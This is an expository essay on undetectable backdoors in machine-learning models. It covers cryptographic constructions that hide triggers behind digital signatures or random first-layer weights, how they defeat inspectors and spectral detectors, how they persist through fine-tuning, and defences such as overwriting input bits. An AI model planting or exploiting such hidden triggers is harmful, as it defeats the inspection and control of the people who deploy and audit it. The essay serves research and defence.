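# Undetectable Backdoors in Neural Networks and the Limits of Verifying That a Model Is Clean

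## What does it mean to say that a model is clean?

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program performs well on a set of examples. Many organisations hire a company with the necessary computers or expertise to train their networks, or download a finished model from a public repository. The supplier can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with secret knowledge control the model's output on chosen inputs. Cryptographers have proved that in some settings no efficient inspection can find a backdoor, even if the inspector reads every weight. These theorems are exact but easy to misread, partly because "this model is clean" can mean two things.

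*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem with the example of a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier takes a customer's record (name, age, income, address and requested loan amount) and outputs "approve" or "refuse". The bank can check the model's accuracy on held-out data, meaning labelled records that Snoogle never saw. With 10,000 such records, the measured accuracy will be within about one percentage point of the true accuracy 95% of the time.

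Accuracy is an average, though, so very rare inputs hardly affect it. Suppose Snoogle has built the model to approve any record with a secret pattern in its least significant digits, and only a 2⁻¹²⁸ share of inputs, called triggers, have that pattern. If the bank runs 10¹² random tests, the chance that any of them hits a trigger is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Running a trillion tests per second for the age of the universe would raise that chance to roughly one in a billion. But Snoogle holds the backdoor key, the secret that turns an ordinary record into a trigger, so it can sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells a customer which digits of the loan request to change.

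### Two senses of "clean"

Suppose the bank asks for a certificate that the classifier is clean. This could mean that the model is clean in origin, which is to say that nobody planted a backdoor while making it. It could also mean that the model is clean in behaviour, so that no input makes the function it computes misbehave in some specified way, such as approving a loan because of a few trailing digits.

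A clean history does not imply clean behaviour, or the reverse. Later training might happen to destroy a planted backdoor, leaving a harmless model with a bad history. It is much more common for a model with a clean history to behave badly. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet for natural backdoors, which are fixed changes that push many different inputs into a wrong class even though nobody planted the weakness. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent about 94% of a 50,000-image test set to a single class. In a model that judged whether film reviews were favourable, inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the test samples. Existing scanners, built to find planted backdoors, caught at most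 65 of the 315. The models are now old, and Tao and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with them, as nearly everyone who downloads a model does.

The same confusion affected TrojAI, a much larger effort to detect backdoors, which it called trojans. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the programme over several years, and its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that false positives were a major problem throughout, because a model that consistently gets one category wrong looks much like a sabotaged one. The evaluators responded by making their models as accurate as they could, and as robust as was reasonable, so that planted behaviour would stand out. That was sensible for a competition, but it means the detectors worked on models in which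 the evaluators had deliberately made trojans easier to distinguish from accidental flaws. The distinction may not matter to a bank that only wants a safe classifier, but it matters a great deal if the bank wants to sue Snoogle.

### The definition

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparing an honest algorithm with a malicious one. In the case of a yes-or-no classifier there are three algorithms:

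- **Train** is the honest procedure. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and outputs a classifier h, whose value is +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse).
- **Backdoor** is the malicious procedure. It has the same access to the data, but outputs a classifier g together with a backdoor key bk.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and outputs an input x′ such that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and g(x′) = −g(x).

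The number γ limits how far the new input can be from the original, so the decision flips with only a slight change to the customer's record. For models that output a score, Activate also takes a target value, which lets the key holder choose the result.

Train is a randomised algorithm. It typically starts from random weights and may also shuffle the data at random, so two honest runs on the same data give different models. "The honest model" is therefore a probability distribution over models, and Backdoor has to imitate that distribution to avoid detection. Tampering with the training randomness is also one way to plant a backdoor.

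How good must the imitation be? A distinguisher is any procedure A that receives a model and outputs a verdict, 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "honest". Its advantage is

|Pr[A(g) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|,

where the probabilities run over all the random choices in the training and in A itself. A distinguisher that accuses every model has advantage zero, as does one that accuses none. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, put the same idea as a game: a referee tosses a coin, hands over an honest or a backdoored model accordingly, and the distinguisher guesses which. The advantage is then |2·Pr[correct guess] − 1|, so being right 60% of the time is an advantage of 0.2.

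An algorithm is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in n, the security parameter, which sets the size of the problem (the inputs must be longer than n). A quantity is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. This threshold is useful because an attempt with a negligible chance of success still has a negligible chance after polynomially many repetitions. Two families of distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution D, the models from Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable from the models from Train.

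If g were noticeably less accurate than h, the bank could efficiently distinguish them by measuring accuracy. An undetectable backdoor therefore has to leave accuracy essentially intact, and its triggers have to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. Any competent attacker's model will pass the bank's held-out test.

### Grades of undetectability

The definition depends on what the distinguisher gets to see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient distinguisher that can only choose inputs and observe the model's outputs has more than negligible advantage. It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for distinguishers that also receive the architecture and every weight. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* illustrates the two cases with two kinds of customer. A company without its own experts hands over its data, lets the supplier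 choose the network, and tests the result as a black box. A company that knows exactly which network it wants, and lacks only the computing power to train it, will inspect the network itself. Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to plant black-box undetectable backdoors in any classifier, and tamper with the training randomness to plant white-box undetectable ones in some simple networks.

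Both grades assume an efficient distinguisher, an assumption that statistical undetectability drops. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) requires the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, weights included, to shrink towards zero as the problem grows. Total variation distance is half the integral of the absolute difference between two probability densities, and it equals the best advantage any distinguisher can achieve, however long it runs. At a distance of 0.05, an inspector with infinite computing power guesses right at most 52.5% of the time when honest and backdoored models are equally likely.

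The statistical grade allows the distinguisher the most computing power, but Bogdanov and colleagues require only that the distinguisher's advantage tend to zero, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues require that it be negligible. An advantage of 1/√n satisfies the statistical definition but not the computational one. So a backdoor can be statistically undetectable in the 2026 sense without being white-box undetectable in the 2022 sense.

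The grades also differ in what they allow the backdoored model to *do*, and here a model can be clean in one sense but not the other. An adversarial example is an input with a slight alteration that makes the model err. Suppose Train produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor for this Train would yield a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example nearby, yet no efficient algorithm could tell this classifier from the robust one. Only the honest model would be clean in behaviour. An algorithm with unlimited computation could tell the two apart by trying every input.

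Under statistical undetectability, backdoored models cannot nearly always contain a flaw that honest models rarely have, because exhaustive search for the flaw would then distinguish the two with a large advantage, which the definition rules out. If backdoored models nearly always contain a flaw, honest models must contain it almost as often. In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, the flaw is a collision: two different inputs to which the model gives unusually similar outputs. Honestly trained models of the same type also contain collisions, but no efficient algorithm can find them. The malicious trainer's model hardly differs from these as a function, but the trainer knows where one of its collisions is. For this kind of misbehaviour, a model can be clean in origin and still almost certainly not be clean in behaviour, so inspecting its behaviour will reveal nothing about how it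 was trained.

### Honest compared with what?

Undetectability is a relation between two procedures, Train and Backdoor, so there is no fact of the matter about whether a single file of weights is "undetectably backdoored". Suppose Train secretly runs Backdoor and discards the key. The two procedures then produce identically distributed models, so the backdoor is perfectly undetectable with respect to Train, but the theorem is worthless. How interesting such a result is depends on how natural its Train is. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) keeps the clause "with respect to the training procedure" in its definition, and Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in that work must themselves contain scrambled circuits that ordinary training does not produce.

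For a model that already exists, such as a downloaded image classifier, even choosing the comparison is hard, because nobody can write down the distribution its weights came from. Choudhary and colleagues therefore build a reference distribution by adding random noise to some of the classifier's weights. The noise is small enough that no output label changes, provided the classifier meets a condition on how confidently it decides. They then show that telling their backdoored models from these noisy ones is as hard as a problem widely believed to be intractable. They justify this reference distribution by arguing that a sound detector must give the same verdict on two models that assign the same label to every input. The noisy models assign the same labels as a clean one, so a detector that rejects them is wrong.

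That is right if "clean" means clean in behaviour, which is what Choudhary and colleagues mean by "functional cleanliness". They call the condition purely behavioural, yet they also describe a clean classifier as one without an "attacker-planted" trigger, and who planted a trigger is a fact about the model's history. This inconsistency matters in practice. If honest suppliers never add such noise to finished weights, a bank could reject every model that shows signs of it, accepting that it would sometimes reject a harmless one. The theorem does not rule out this strategy, because a test for noise does not have to distinguish the backdoored models from the noisy reference. Whether such a test would work on real weights is an empirical question.

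A defender with no reference is worse off, for reasons unrelated to cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that universal detection, by a method that knows nothing about the adversary, is impossible unless the data can take only very few values. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, similarly conclude that without assumptions about how the data are structured, a pattern planted in a training set is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Both papers allow for detectors that do make assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues build one. In the cryptographic theorems, by contrast, the distinguisher fails even though it knows the honest procedure and the attacker's algorithm, and lacks only the attacker's secret random choices.

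### Planted weaknesses and natural ones

If classifiers have adversarial examples anyway, what does a backdoor add? The natural ones do seem hard to avoid. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, give the geometric reason. Let the inputs be strings of n bits, all equally likely, and let the classifier err on a small share μ of them. By an inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand, the share of inputs within b bit-flips of an error is at least

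1 − e^(−b²/n)/μ.

If n = 10,000, the error rate is 1%, and b = 300 (three times √n), the bound is almost 99%. Nearly every correctly classified input is therefore within 300 bit flips of a misclassified one, however the classifier works internally. The argument leaves out a small fraction of inputs, and it assumes that the bits are independent, which the fields of a loan record are not. It is still a persuasive explanation of why adversarial examples keep turning up.

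A planted backdoor can improve on natural adversarial examples by working on every input with certainty, and the change it needs can grow as slowly as a power of log n, far more slowly than √n. On short inputs, constants determine which change is smaller, and it may not be the planted one. A backdoor can also exist where natural adversarial examples do not, as with the perfectly robust Train above. Goldwasser and colleagues say that using the backdoor requires the key, whereas anybody may stumble on a natural adversarial example.

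An undetectable backdoor does not necessarily give the key holder an advantage over outsiders. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that the 2022 paper never compares what the key holder can do with what an outsider can do without the key. They report that in one of its two white-box constructions, the outsider can efficiently do better. Their own definition also requires that no efficient algorithm can find even one collision of a certain quality without the key, and that the key yields a better collision for every input.

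Whoever plants a backdoor may also worry that customers will learn to use it themselves. Snoogle's first customer has both an original record and its altered version. If Activate always adds the same secret vector to the input, that customer can recover the key by subtracting one record from the other, and then help friends for free. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing activated inputs does not help anyone change the model's output on new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues define this by comparing two attackers. One receives only the model g. The other also may submit polynomially many inputs of its choice and get back their activated versions. Each tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs that g classifies differently, and the second may not reuse an activated input it was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the second kind, some efficient attacker of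 the first kind succeeds as often, up to a negligible gap.

Non-replicability is defined by a comparison because g may have natural adversarial examples that anyone can find. A flat statement that nobody can find a new pair would then be false for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The lecture notes use a simpler definition without the comparison, in which finding a working x′ must be hard given only g. This suits models that are otherwise robust, but it does not cover the customer who has already bought one altered record. Non-replicability is also independent of undetectability. It protects Snoogle's business but does not determine whether the bank could detect the backdoor or recognise a trigger when one arrives.

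### What a proof adds

Before 2022, and mostly since, researchers studied hidden backdoors by trial and error. One group would publish an attack, another would find a statistical trace that it left in the weights or outputs, and a third would modify the attack to suppress the trace. Choudhary and colleagues describe this cycle and its weakness. An attack that evades three named detectors may be caught by a fourth. Likewise, a detector's success against every known attack is no evidence that it would catch one designed to evade it. Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the situation "reminds me of the 1950s and 1960s in cryptography", when people built systems that seemed to work but had no theory of why.

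A proof of undetectability ends the cycle for the attack it covers, because it applies to all efficient distinguishers, including those that nobody has invented yet. The proof works by reduction. It shows that any efficient distinguisher with more than negligible advantage could be used as a subroutine to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve, such as forging a digital signature.

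The guarantee holds only for the named Train and the stated kind of access, in the limit of large n, and only if the underlying problem is hard. The white-box proofs of 2022 concern networks with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights that training leaves unchanged, while modern networks have many layers and training adjusts all of them. Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that with more layers it becomes "way, way, way more annoying to actually prove stuff".

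## Can a backdoor hide from someone who can only query the model?

Yes, and a supplier can hide one in any classifier. In the simplest construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the supplier trains a classifier normally, then attaches a small program that checks each input for a secret pattern and overrides the classifier's decision when the pattern is present. How well this hides the backdoor depends on the pattern.

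### A secret checksum

Suppose each loan record is a long string of bits. Snoogle reserves one position for the decision it wants, divides the rest into n groups, and picks a secret bit for each group. A record passes the check if the parity of the bits in every group (1 if the number of ones is odd, 0 if even) equals that group's secret bit. If the record passes, the model returns the decision in the reserved position. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's usual output.

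For example, take three groups of four bits, with secret bits 1, 0, 1. The record 0110 1011 0001 has parities 0, 1, 1, so the first two groups don't match the secret bits. Snoogle flips any one bit in each of those groups, and the record passes. With only three groups, one record in eight would pass by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest n = 2,048 groups, in an input much longer than n. Any given record passes by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but Snoogle can make any record pass by flipping at most n bits, plus one for the decision.

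This already fools a bank that can only submit records and see the decisions. Until one of its records passes the check, every answer comes from the ordinary classifier and carries no information about the secret bits. The chance that q queries include a passing record is therefore at most q/2ⁿ, no matter how the bank chooses them or how much computing it does in between.

Snoogle's secret bits are stored in the model, so anyone who reads the code can copy them and activate records for free. Customers can also learn to activate records without seeing the code, because all activated records satisfy the same n parity equations. With roughly as many activated records as a record has bits, they can recover the equations by linear algebra and set up a competing business.

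### Replacing the checksum with a signature

Snoogle needs a pattern that the model can recognise but that nobody can produce by studying the model. Digital signatures, which people normally use to prove who wrote a message, have this property. A signature scheme has three algorithms. Key generation produces a secret signing key and a verification key that anyone may see. Signing takes the signing key and a message, and returns a string of bits called the signature. Verification takes the verification key, a message and a claimed signature, and accepts or rejects the signature.

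In the security definition, an attacker has the verification key and can request signatures on polynomially many messages of their choice. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of producing a new message-signature pair that verification accepts. "Strongly" means that even a new signature on an already signed message counts as a forgery.

To build the backdoor, Snoogle treats each record as having three parts: the main contents w, a single bit y for the desired decision, and n bits σ that can hold a signature. If h is the honest classifier and vk the verification key, the backdoored classifier g is

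g(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. For a customer who wants a loan, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, y), and writes the signature over σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. If a friend copies the same digits into a different record, verification rejects them because the signature covers w.

### Finding a trigger means forging a signature

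A short proof shows that queries cannot expose this backdoor. Suppose an efficient distinguisher that can only query the model tells g from h with advantage ε. The two models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so the probability that the distinguisher submits an input with a valid signature must be at least ε.

A forger who has somebody else's verification key but not the signing key can exploit this. The forger trains an honest classifier and attaches a verifier containing the verification key, neither of which requires the signing key. The forger then runs the distinguisher on this model, applies Verify to each of the distinguisher's queries, and outputs the first one that Verify accepts. This produces a forgery with probability at least ε, so if the scheme is unforgeable, ε must be negligible.

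The same argument works if the forger hands over the model's complete code. So even a person who reads the code and sees that it contains a verifier cannot efficiently find an input on which g and h differ. The argument also explains why accuracy tests fail. If the two models disagreed noticeably often on ordinary records, someone could forge signatures by drawing such records at random.

The resulting theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure, including any invented later to produce robust classifiers, has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and cryptographers can build a strongly unforgeable signature scheme from any such function. The existence of one-way functions is about as weak an assumption as cryptography offers. According to Quanta Magazine's summary, the backdoor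 exists so long as any kind of cryptography is possible. Snoogle does not need the training data, since it can attach the verifier to a finished model, and so could anyone else who handles the model before the bank receives it.

The backdoor is non-replicable for a similar reason. Suppose an outsider buys many activated records and then produces a new pair of nearby records that g classifies differently. Neither record can carry a new valid signature, because the outsider would have had to forge it. If the outsider also reuses no purchased record, both decisions must come from h, and the pair is a natural adversarial example. The outsider could have found such a pair without buying anything, by replacing Snoogle's verification key in the model with a home-made one and signing any number of practice records. This argument needs the ban on reuse to cover both records, but Goldwasser and colleagues'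 definition requires only one to be new, so an outsider could meet it by handing back a purchased pair in reverse order.

### From bits to real numbers

The verifier described so far could be ordinary software running beside the network, but Snoogle may prefer to deliver a single neural network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is possible, because any circuit of logic gates can be rewritten as a network of threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches some value and 0 otherwise. To keep the number of layers small, they include a transcript of the whole verification computation in the new signature, so the network only has to check many small steps in parallel and confirm that all are correct. With signature schemes based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), four layers are enough, so a network that already has four or more layers gets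 no deeper.

The proof assumes that inputs are strings of bits, whereas most neural networks accept any real numbers. Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA cryptosystem, objects in his lecture *Deep Neural Cryptography* that the 2022 construction avoids this difficulty by allowing only zeros and ones. Goldwasser and colleagues do note that the sign of a real number can represent a bit, which works if the verifier applies an exact threshold. But many modern networks use ReLU units, which output max(x, 0). ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so they cannot jump from 0 to 1 at a point, as an exact threshold does.

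Shamir gives an example of a pattern that is hard to find with one kind of query and easy to find with another. The function ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) equals 1 on the bit string 101 and 0 on the other seven three-bit strings. In an n-bit version, finding the special string takes on the order of 2ⁿ queries if the inputs must be bits, but only n if they can be real numbers. The searcher starts each query with 0.5 in every position, then adds n to the position being tested. The output is positive if the special string has a 1 in that position and zero if it has a 0.

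A ReLU network that verifies signatures might accept a string of fractions that corresponds to no valid signature. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Shamir's lecture, fixes this by adding a constant number of layers and a modest number of units. The repaired network rounds inputs that are close to 0 or 1 and outputs zero if any input falls between about 0.33 and 0.66. Anyone who finds a real-valued signature that this network accepts can then convert it into an ordinary forged signature, which restores the reduction.

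That proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, attacked a network protected this way that computes AES, a standard encryption cipher. They recovered its 128-bit secret key with 128 queries in all four number formats they tried. An extra clamp on the inputs blocks their attack, but it is still unknown whether the construction as a whole can be proved secure in finite precision. The attack does not break Snoogle's backdoor, because a signature verifier contains no secret key. But rounding does make the guarantee weaker for a verifier made of ReLU units than for one written as ordinary code, which can convert its input to exact bits.

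### What a working version costs

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the backdoor for image classifiers, with the verifier as a separate block and the signature hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, stayed at 80.11% on images without a valid signature and fell to 1.03% on images with one. With the longer of two signature types, though, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running the classifier.

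A delay like that could reveal the backdoor to a bank that times the model's answers. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because black-box undetectability concerns only the model's outputs. Ngo and colleagues expect better engineering to shorten the delay. The delay also matters less for larger networks, which take longer to run anyway.

The signature also has to fit in the input. The shorter type that Ngo and colleagues used takes 64 bytes (512 bits), and the longer one, designed to resist quantum computers, takes 2,420 bytes (19,360 bits). Each small image in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, has 3,072 colour values, so at one bit per value it can hold the short signature but not the long one. A loan record with five short fields would have trouble holding either. Snoogle's trick is more plausible for photographs, long documents or records with hundreds of fields.

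### Does fine-tuning remove it?

A bank that cannot find a backdoor might try to destroy it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning normally uses gradient descent. A loss function measures the model's errors, and the gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight varies on its own. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, so a weight whose gradient is zero does not change.

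The verifier tends to survive when the bank trains the model on new data. The bank has no triggers to include in that data, so the verifier rejects every example. If the verifier's final unit outputs a constant zero whenever it rejects, as a threshold or ReLU unit can, small changes to the verifier's internal weights do not affect the loss, so their gradient is zero. The classifier still learns from the new data while the backdoor stays in place.

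Goldwasser and colleagues then prove more generally that any network of depth d can be rewritten as a network of depth d + 1 that computes the same function and that gradient descent never changes, whatever the loss. The new network is only a constant factor larger. It consists of three copies of the original side by side, followed by a unit that outputs the majority of their yes-or-no answers. Changing one weight inside one copy can alter only that copy's answer, so the majority stays the same.

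Small changes to the majority unit's own weights don't affect the output either. The unit multiplies each of the three answers by 1, adds them up, and outputs "yes" if the total is at least 3/2. Since the copies always agree, the total is either 0 or 3, so the threshold could move anywhere between those values, or any one multiplier could fall as low as −1/2, without changing the output. No small change to a single weight affects the output, so every entry in the gradient is zero.

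This result is limited because it protects the network only against changes to one weight at a time. If a defender adds random noise to all the weights, two copies may fail together and outvote the third. The proof also covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs, which excludes weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight a little at each step regardless of the model's errors. Even without the extra copies, a network of hard thresholds has a zero gradient almost everywhere, which is why engineers train networks with smoother units. Finally, a fully frozen network cannot learn anything new, so if the bank fine-tunes its model on a year of new loan data and no weight changes, it will know that something is wrong.

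Freezing only the verifier avoids this giveaway and is the more realistic threat. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes another way to make backdoors last in language models. The attacker chooses triggers so that the training signal for the backdoor points in nearly the same direction as the one for ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning that improves ordinary performance then tends to preserve the backdoor. So the bank cannot assume that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor, although neither result shows that every form of retraining would fail to remove one.

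### Overwriting the signature and opening the box

A much easier remedy is to destroy the signature before the input reaches the model. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that if the signature can only be in the last few positions of the input, the bank can replace those positions with zeros or random bits, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. A random string has a negligible chance of being a valid signature, since otherwise anyone could forge one by guessing.

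How much this reduces accuracy depends on the information in those positions. The trailing digits of a requested loan amount hardly matter, but Snoogle decides where the signature goes and could put it in fields that the classifier needs. It could also use an error-correcting code, which spreads the signature over more positions so that the verifier can still recover it after some damage. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such a backdoor would withstand disturbances much smaller than the change that activates it. A bank that does not know the layout would have to overwrite or add noise to everything that might hold a signature, which would make the classifier somewhat less accurate.

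If the bank can inspect the model, it has a simpler option, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the verifier from someone who reads the weights. Michael Kim, a co-author of the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the verifier might be a piece of Python code that "just says 'If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different.'" In *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, van Harskamp (2025) built a version with RSA signatures and also found the verifier easy to spot in the model's structure. A second version does the verification mostly with matrix operations, so it looks more like part of a network, but it has no proof of white-box undetectability. Stronger obfuscation might disguise the verifier further.

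After finding the verifier, the bank can delete it and keep the classifier. Even with the complete code, the bank could not make a working trigger, because the model contains the verification key but not the signing key.

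## Can a backdoor hide from someone who reads every weight?

An inspector who reads the weights can spot a signature verifier because honestly trained models don't contain one. To avoid detection, Snoogle has to hide its backdoor in numbers that an honestly trained model would also contain and that nobody expects to follow a pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues found such numbers in networks whose first layer is random. For two simple networks of this kind, they planted backdoors that are white-box undetectable, even to an inspector who also has the training data. In both cases, Snoogle runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

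### A network with a random first layer

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. The network has a single hidden layer of m units. Unit i has a weight vector rᵢ, with one entry for each entry of the input, and a phase bᵢ between 0 and 1. Given an input x, it computes the feature

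φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨rᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here ⟨rᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The output layer multiplies each feature by a weight aᵢ and sums these products, and the model approves the loan if the total is positive.

The honest algorithm draws every entry of every rᵢ from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and draws the phases uniformly. Training then adjusts only the output weights aᵢ. An inspector therefore expects an honest network to contain a large table of numbers with no pattern. Snoogle supplies a table that looks the same but comes from a different distribution.

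### Flipping every feature at once

The backdoor key is a vector s. Snoogle draws each rᵢ so that ⟨rᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 3.5. To activate an input x, Snoogle adds s to it. Since ⟨rᵢ, x + s⟩ = ⟨rᵢ, x⟩ + ⟨rᵢ, s⟩, this shifts the cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign.

If a unit has ⟨r, x⟩ + b = 0.2, its feature is cos(2π·0.2) = 0.309. If ⟨r, s⟩ = 3.5, adding s to the input changes the feature to cos(2π·3.7) = −0.309. If two more units have the values 0.45 and 0.9, their features for the original input are −0.951 and 0.809. With output weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, the weighted sum of the three features is −0.24, and the model refuses the loan. Adding s flips the sign of all three features, whichever half-integer ⟨r, s⟩ is for each unit, so the sum becomes +0.24 and the model approves the loan.

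That argument doesn't depend on the output weights, so the flip works however the bank or Snoogle trains the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this includes training methods designed to make the classifier provably robust.

The inner products are only approximately half-integers, so each new feature differs slightly from the exact negative of the original. If ⟨r, s⟩ is 3.499, the new feature is −0.315 instead of −0.309. These errors could add up across thousands of units and prevent the flip when the original total was close to zero. The theorem therefore assumes that the total is never too close to zero on valid inputs, and Snoogle makes the inner products accurate enough for that margin. Records near the boundary are no safer in practice, since ordinary adversarial methods can usually push them across it.

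The lecture notes of Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant in which ⟨rᵢ, s⟩ is close to a whole number. In the example, a shift of 3 instead of 3.5 leaves the feature at 0.309. Every feature is then the same for x + s as for x, so the model gives both inputs the same output however long s is, which produces collisions between distant inputs. The half-integer version instead makes the model decide differently on inputs that are meant to be close.

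Snoogle could even give the bank a valid cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The backdoor would still be there unless the bank had also supplied or certified the random numbers. Revealing those numbers afterwards wouldn't help, because they are the first-layer weights, which the bank can already read.

### Continuous learning with errors

Why can't an inspector find the pattern? The proof relies on a problem that Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in *Continuous LWE* (2020), continuous learning with errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of n independent standard normal numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. There are two possibilities. Either every z is uniformly random and has nothing to do with y, or there is a secret direction u, a vector of length 1, such that

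z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1).

"Mod 1" means only the fractional part is kept. The number γ determines how fast z cycles as y moves along u, and e is a small random error with standard deviation β. The solver must decide which of the two possibilities holds. The older learning with errors (LWE) problem, a foundation of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers, has the same form but uses whole numbers modulo some q.

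Suppose we keep only the vectors y whose z is close to 1/2. If z is unrelated to y, the remaining vectors are still ordinary normal vectors. If there is a secret direction, they lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to it and look normal in every other direction. Song and Tang (2021), in *Continuous Learning with Errors*, call these layers "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are 1/γ apart, and each is about β/γ thick. Setting s = γu makes ⟨y, s⟩ nearly a half-integer for every remaining vector, which is what Snoogle needs from its first-layer weights. The 2020 paper kept the vectors with z near 0, and Goldwasser and colleagues kept those with z near 1/2 instead.

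An efficient distinguisher that could tell Snoogle's networks from honest ones would also solve CLWE. Someone with a CLWE problem could keep the vectors with z near 1/2, use them as the first layer of a network, train the output layer in the normal way, and give the network to the distinguisher. The network has exactly the honest distribution if z was random, and the distribution that Snoogle produces if there was a secret direction. They could therefore use the distinguisher's output to solve the CLWE problem with the same advantage. This works without the key, whether the distinguisher examines the weights, the outputs, the training data or all of them.

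CLWE in turn is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which also underlie some of the signature schemes above. The original proof turns an efficient CLWE solver into an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems of this kind, provided that γ is at least 2√n and β shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later reduced LWE directly to CLWE, so the hardness of lattice problems for classical computers also supports the hardness of CLWE.

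The errors are essential. Song and Tang note that LLL, a well-known lattice algorithm, efficiently solves CLWE if the errors are zero or exponentially small. So Snoogle can't make every inner product an exact half-integer, or exponentially close to one. But the hardness proof still holds if the errors shrink as fast as any fixed power of 1/n, and in theory some such power is small enough for the backdoor to flip every decision with an adequate margin.

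### How large a change the key needs

A key with entries in every position would alter the whole loan record, so Goldwasser and colleagues hide a smaller version of the problem inside the large one. Snoogle picks k of the record's d positions at random, makes the weights at those positions follow the pancake pattern in k dimensions, and fills the rest of the table with numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The key is zero outside the k positions and has length 2√k. For any constant c, k can be as small as d^(1/c). With d = 10,000 and c = 4, the key changes ten entries and has length 6.3.

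The proof now relies on the hardness of CLWE in k dimensions instead of d. Ten dimensions are far too few for cryptography, however many entries the record has. The theorem describes what happens as k grows with d. For a particular bank, Snoogle would have to choose between changing few entries and being hard to detect.

Whether a change of 6.3 is small also depends on how the bank measures its inputs. Each of the ten altered entries moves by about 2 units, on the scale where the network's weights are standard normal. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, who implemented the construction in 2026, note that adding the key makes sense only if the result is still a meaningful input. That is more plausible for the pixels of an image than for a loan record in which one of the ten entries is the number of dependants.

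### Why unusual variance doesn't reveal it

Many backdoor detectors use spectral methods. They treat the data or weights as points and look for a direction in which the points are unusually spread out. Such a direction is often a sign of tampering, because a planted pattern tends to add variance in some direction.

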